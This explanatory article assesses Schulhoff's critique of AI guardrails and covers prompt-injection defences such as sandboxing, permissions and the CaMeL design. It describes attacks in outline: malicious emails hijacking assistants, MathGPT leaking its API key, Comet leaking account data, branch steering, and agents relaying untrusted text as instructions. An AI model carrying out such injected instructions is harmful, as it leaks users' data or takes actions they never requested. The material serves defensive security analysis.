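In September 2025, three months before Schulhoff's interview, Palo Alto Networks warned of the "Guardrail Trap", the assumption that keyword lists, prompt filters and vendors' guardrails are enough. The company recommends protecting an AI system throughout its life cycle, and sells a product for this called Prisma AIRS, which includes red teaming and monitoring of AI systems while they run.

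Blue41, which sells software that monitors how agents behave, argues that attacks differ so much between applications that a guardrail built for one is of limited use in another. It prefers to watch for unusual actions, such as an agent opening a database it has never touched before, because these reveal an attack however it is worded. It still advises companies to keep their guardrails for known attacks, and says its own product can update them as new attacks appear. But if an email assistant that forwards mail all day is tricked into forwarding one more message, the only unusual sign is the new address, and a monitor that flagged every new address would raise too many false alarms.

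All these firms recommend something they sell, which is a reason to be wary of their remedies. Mindgard, for example, tells buyers to hire independent red teamers and to test continuously. The firms' diagnosis is better supported, because guardrails showed the same weakness under adaptive attack in the joint study.

Insiders told Schulhoff about fabricated statistics and products that fail outside English. He writes that he had permission to pass on these anonymous complaints, that none came from companies he had worked with, and that some or all had already appeared on public forums. Mindgard says that several customers came to it after finding a large gap between a vendor's claimed detection rate and the product's performance in use. This supports the complaint about misleading evaluations, although these customers are also anonymous and Mindgard has an interest in repeating what they said.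 It does not support the charge of fabrication, since a vendor can honestly report a high detection rate from an easy test. Buyers can check the complaint about languages by translating a set of test prompts into their customers' languages and comparing the results with those in English.

### The market correction that he predicted

Schulhoff predicted a market correction in which the vendors' revenue would dry up as customers realised that guardrails do not work. He expected it within a year of December 2025, and perhaps within six months, so the forecast can now be checked. He said he knew from people in the business that these companies were not earning much. Established cybersecurity firms had been paying a lot for AI security startups, and he thought they would not get the growth they hoped for. His post also predicts a correction but gives no date.

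There is little sign of it with about two weeks of his year left. Palo Alto Networks told investors in June 2026 that Prisma AIRS was the fastest-scaling product in its history. On its *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) in September, the company reported adding nearly $1 billion of annual recurring revenue in one quarter, in a category that covers far more than AI. Mindgard wrote in mid-2026 that there were hundreds of guardrail products on the market and that demand was growing rapidly. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, said in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used its software, 130,000 of them every month, and that teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500 relied on it.

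None of these figures isolates the revenue Schulhoff was talking about. Prisma AIRS bundles guardrails with controls on permissions and data access that he would be happy to see companies buy, so its growth could conceal weak demand for guardrails. Promptfoo gives away an open-source version, so its user numbers are a poor guide to its sales, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reports that the parties did not disclose the terms of the deal. A smaller correction among firms that sell only guardrails may have gone unnoticed. But he predicted an obvious collapse that would empty the market, which was still growing in late 2026.

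Growing sales do not show that guardrails work if, as Schulhoff argues, buyers cannot tell whether they do. But he expected buyers to discover within a year that guardrails don't work, so either they still haven't or they consider an imperfect filter worth the money.

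## What does he advise companies to do instead?

Schulhoff thinks most companies that buy guardrails don't have the problem that guardrails are meant to solve. He writes that adversarial robustness will not be a concern in 99% of cases, though he gives no source for the figure. His advice depends on which data an AI system can reach and which actions it can take, so it differs for chatbots, systems that look up documents, systems that run code, and agents.

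### Chatbots that only talk

For a chatbot that answers questions and isn't connected to other software, Schulhoff recommends no special defence, because someone who tricks a shop's chatbot into producing hate speech could have got the same from ChatGPT. On Lenny's Podcast he added that a prankster can fake an embarrassing answer by editing the web page in their own browser, and nobody could prove that the chatbot hadn't written it.

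A company that keeps logs could prove it, though, and he recommends keeping them. The argument also fails for a bot that posts in public. He himself describes a Twitter bot that promoted remote work until users tricked it into threatening the US president. Those posts appeared on the company's own account, and the company eventually shut the bot down.

What a company owes its own users also depends little on whether the same material is available elsewhere. A ten-year-old using a homework helper may come across sexual content without trying to trick the tool, and would not otherwise have gone looking for it. Depending on the country and the product, the company may have legal duties to protect that child. A simple filter can help here because most users are not attackers. Schulhoff could reply that this is a matter of safety, which he separates from security in his post. But a company that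 took "nothing" as complete advice for a public chatbot could overlook this safety problem.

### Systems that look up documents or run code

Many companies connect a chatbot to their documents so that it can look up answers, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Schulhoff's only advice for these systems is to set data permissions correctly. The safest way is for the search software to check what each person may see before it sends the model anything. If the model receives the payroll file with instructions to keep it secret, an employee may find a way to make the model reveal it.

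Permissions do not help when an outsider wrote the document. A supplier's brochure could contain text that makes the assistant recommend that supplier, and the buyer would get bad advice even if no data leaked. Schulhoff was more careful in the interview than in the post. He limited his reassurance to simple systems that don't search the internet and hold only the current user's data.

His example of a system that runs code is MathGPT, a website that solved math problems. It sent each problem to the language model GPT-3 twice, once for an answer and once for a program to calculate it. It then ran the program on the same server as the website. Someone got the model to write a program that revealed the site's secrets, including the key to its OpenAI account, and reported the flaw to the owner.

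The remedy is to run such programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which they cannot reach the rest of the system. Schulhoff says this completely solves prompt injection in MathGPT's case. It would be more accurate to say it makes prompt injection harmless. Users could still make the model write malicious programs, but those programs could not reach anything worth stealing, provided the sandbox did not contain the key or have unrestricted internet access.

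### Agents that read strangers' text

Schulhoff sees the danger in agents that read material from outsiders and can also act. He advises companies to assume that a user can extract any data the AI can reach and trigger any action it can take, in any order. With an email assistant, anyone who can send its owner a message must count as a user. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) links to his own similar warning about a "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication.

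The rule is a planning assumption. Even though the email assistant leaked nothing in 6,000 attempts, a company still has to plan for the next attempt succeeding. For example, if a support agent can look up orders and issue refunds, a company following the rule would give it access only to the current customer's records and have the payment system cap refunds. A successful attack would then cost at most the cap.

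Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by 11 authors from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft. They recommend designing agents that cannot carry out arbitrary tasks, and accept that this makes the agents less useful.

### CaMeL, and the email example done correctly

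CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, is the most developed design of this kind that Schulhoff discusses. He said it reads the user's request and grants only the permissions that request needs. An assistant asked to summarise emails could read them but not send any, so a malicious email could not make it leak anything. He said CaMeL does not work when a task needs permission to both read and send, as in his example of forwarding operational emails to a chief of staff.

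Schulhoff's account of CaMeL was wrong. On 10 February 2026 he added a note to his post calling the account a mischaracterisation and saying that this type of attack does not work against CaMeL. He left the old text below the note and wrote that he hoped to amend it fully when he had time. The interview contains the same mistake.

CaMeL controls the steps of a task and the movement of data between them. Willison explains its main parts, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it labels data. It could handle the forwarding request as follows:

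1. A planning model sees the owner's request and none of the emails. It writes a short program that fetches today's emails, has a second model judge whether each is operational, and forwards those that are to the chief of staff, whose address comes from the owner's contacts.
2. The second model reads the emails, including the stranger's. It has no tools, and the program accepts only a yes or no from it for each email.
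3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it, and anything derived from that data inherits the labels.
4. Before each email goes out, the interpreter checks the labels against the owner's rules. The address came from a trusted source and the chief of staff may read the owner's mail, so the email goes through.

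The stranger writes a message asking the assistant to send them mail. The program has no step for sending that mail, and the model that reads the message cannot add one, so the attack fails even though the task involves both reading and sending.

The labels matter when an address comes from untrusted text. In Willison's example from the CaMeL paper, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can tamper with the notes can substitute another address without changing the plan. Because the address is labeled as coming from the notes, the interpreter can block the email or prompt the user to approve it.

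Some risks remain. The stranger could persuade the second model that the stranger's own email is operational, and the chief of staff would then receive it from a trusted colleague. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this "branch steering", because the attacker influences which of the plan's approved paths the agent takes. CaMeL also cannot tell whether the information in a document is true. If a user asks an agent to pay whatever a bill says and an attacker has altered the bill, the agent may pay the attacker, unless a rule stops payments based on untrusted documents.

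### What CaMeL costs

In the published results for CaMeL with GPT-4o, no attacks succeeded in AgentDojo, the simulated workplace used in the study of twelve defences, but the agent completed only 53.6% of its ordinary tasks. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compare this with 83% for an undefended agent in their own test. CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median task, which makes the model more expensive to run.

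CaMeL's score of zero successful attacks is limited evidence that it is secure. In a test by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, a simple filter that removes suspicious text also scored zero and let the agent complete 74% of its tasks. They conclude that the attacks in such tests are too weak. Schulhoff's objection to static tests applies to CaMeL's score as much as to a vendor's. The better argument for CaMeL is that its planning model never sees the attacker's text, so rewording an attack cannot change the plan.

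In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two newer models. With its rules on, CaMeL blocked the attack in every run that finished, but it completed only 37.5% of ordinary tasks. With the rules off, it completed 67% with one model and 71% with the other, and attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 finished runs. Keeping the planner away from untrusted text therefore provided most of the protection in this test. The rules stopped the few remaining attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. A bank might accept that reduction, but a company whose agent only books meeting rooms probably would not.

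There is some evidence that CaMeL may reduce performance less with better models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested teams of agents on industrial maintenance tasks, without the rules. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the planner had to fix its plan before seeing any data. If an email shows that the assistant must also check a calendar, an ordinary agent can do so, but CaMeL can only if its plan allowed for it. The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer through its screen, where almost anything may appear. When Foerster and colleagues adapted the design to such agents, they kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

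CaMeL can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues protected each agent in a team separately and found that an attack could still succeed, because one agent passed on untrusted text and the next treated it as instructions from its user. This happened in about 0.5% of attacked test cases with each of two older models and never with the other three. A stricter way of passing messages between the agents brought the rate to zero. Garby and colleagues found that secrets could leak through gaps in how CaMeL's software tracks data.

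Schulhoff's practical objection still applies after his correction. CaMeL is a design that each company has to build into its own software, and he doubts that most engineering teams have the time or skill to do this. Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date.

### Asking a person first

When CaMeL's rules don't determine whether an action is safe, the system can ask the user. Schulhoff calls human approval very good for security, but he expects the market to reject it because people want to give an AI a task and hear nothing until it is done. He thinks research on human approval is useful for now but will be of little use in the long run.

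He may overestimate the security. The CaMeL paper warns of user fatigue, in which people who see too many requests approve them all. Willison points out that even Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. An owner whose assistant asks them to approve 60 emails a day will soon approve them automatically.

He may also be too pessimistic about the market, since an assistant could ask for approval only when an action is risky. It could forward mail to known colleagues without asking and stop only when the recipient's address came from a stranger's email. Its owner might then see two requests a day and actually read them. People already confirm large bank transfers, and they may accept a similar interruption from an agent when a mistake would be serious.

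### What he thinks is worth paying for

Schulhoff recommends logging all of an AI system's inputs and outputs, mainly so that a company can learn how people use the system and improve it. He sees little security value in this, because only the leading laboratories can fix the model. But after an attack, a company can also use the logs to find out which emails an agent sent and whose data they contained, which it needs to know before it can warn anyone.

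On the podcast he praised two firms for their compliance and inventory tools. Trustible, whose founder he knows, helps companies keep up with AI legislation. With Repello's tool, a security chief who knows of three chatbots might discover that the company has 16, plus five other AI systems. Companies need this inventory first because they can't restrict systems they have forgotten about. Repello also sells guardrails and automated red teaming, so he objects to those products rather than to every firm that sells them. According to the episode's page, Rachitsky may be an investor in companies discussed.

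His main advice is to employ people who understand both AI and conventional security. In his account of MathGPT, such a person would have asked what the worst possible output was and where it would run. He leans towards hiring AI researchers, and he sells training in this combination of skills. But sandboxes, permissions and spending caps are conventional security measures, and he says that security professionals are the ones who can help in the short term. A company with a good security team may only need to teach it that anyone whose text reaches a model can influence what the model does.

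Finally, he says that if a company cannot make an agent safe by restricting it, perhaps the company should not deploy it.

### Has the harm that he predicted arrived?

In December 2025 Schulhoff predicted that tricked AI agents would start to cause real-world harm within a year. His prediction would come true if someone's text made an agent misbehave and a person or company suffered a loss as a result.

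The two main cases he discussed from 2025 fall short on the second point. In the ServiceNow case, the researcher used a seemingly harmless agent to recruit more powerful ones. Schulhoff said this might be the first case he had heard of with actual damage, but it was a demonstration and he identified no victim. Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, could leak a user's account data after reading a malicious web page. By his account, Perplexity said it had fixed the flaw but had not, and then the same thing happened again. He wrote in his post that such problems had not yet occurred "in the wild".

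A third case from 2025 makes the forecast harder to judge. Schulhoff described how attackers got Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to carry out a cyberattack. The attackers were the agent's own users, so this was closer to a jailbreak than to a stranger hijacking someone else's assistant. If it counts, harm from tricked agents had begun before he predicted it.

Attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. Cabral (2026) reports the company's explanation in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist*. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), a tampered download for developers, a fake recruitment process and internal AI tools helped the attackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on the exchange's wallets. In *It Turns Out Binance's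 $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, Landymore (2026) blames employees who let AI write their software.

None of these explanations involves prompt injection. Intruders who have taken over an employee's account can use an AI tool as that employee would, so they don't need prompt injection. The theft therefore does not confirm Schulhoff's forecast, but it supports his advice about permissions. An internal tool with no route to the wallet engineers' devices could not have helped the attackers reach those devices, whether they used prompt injection or a stolen account.
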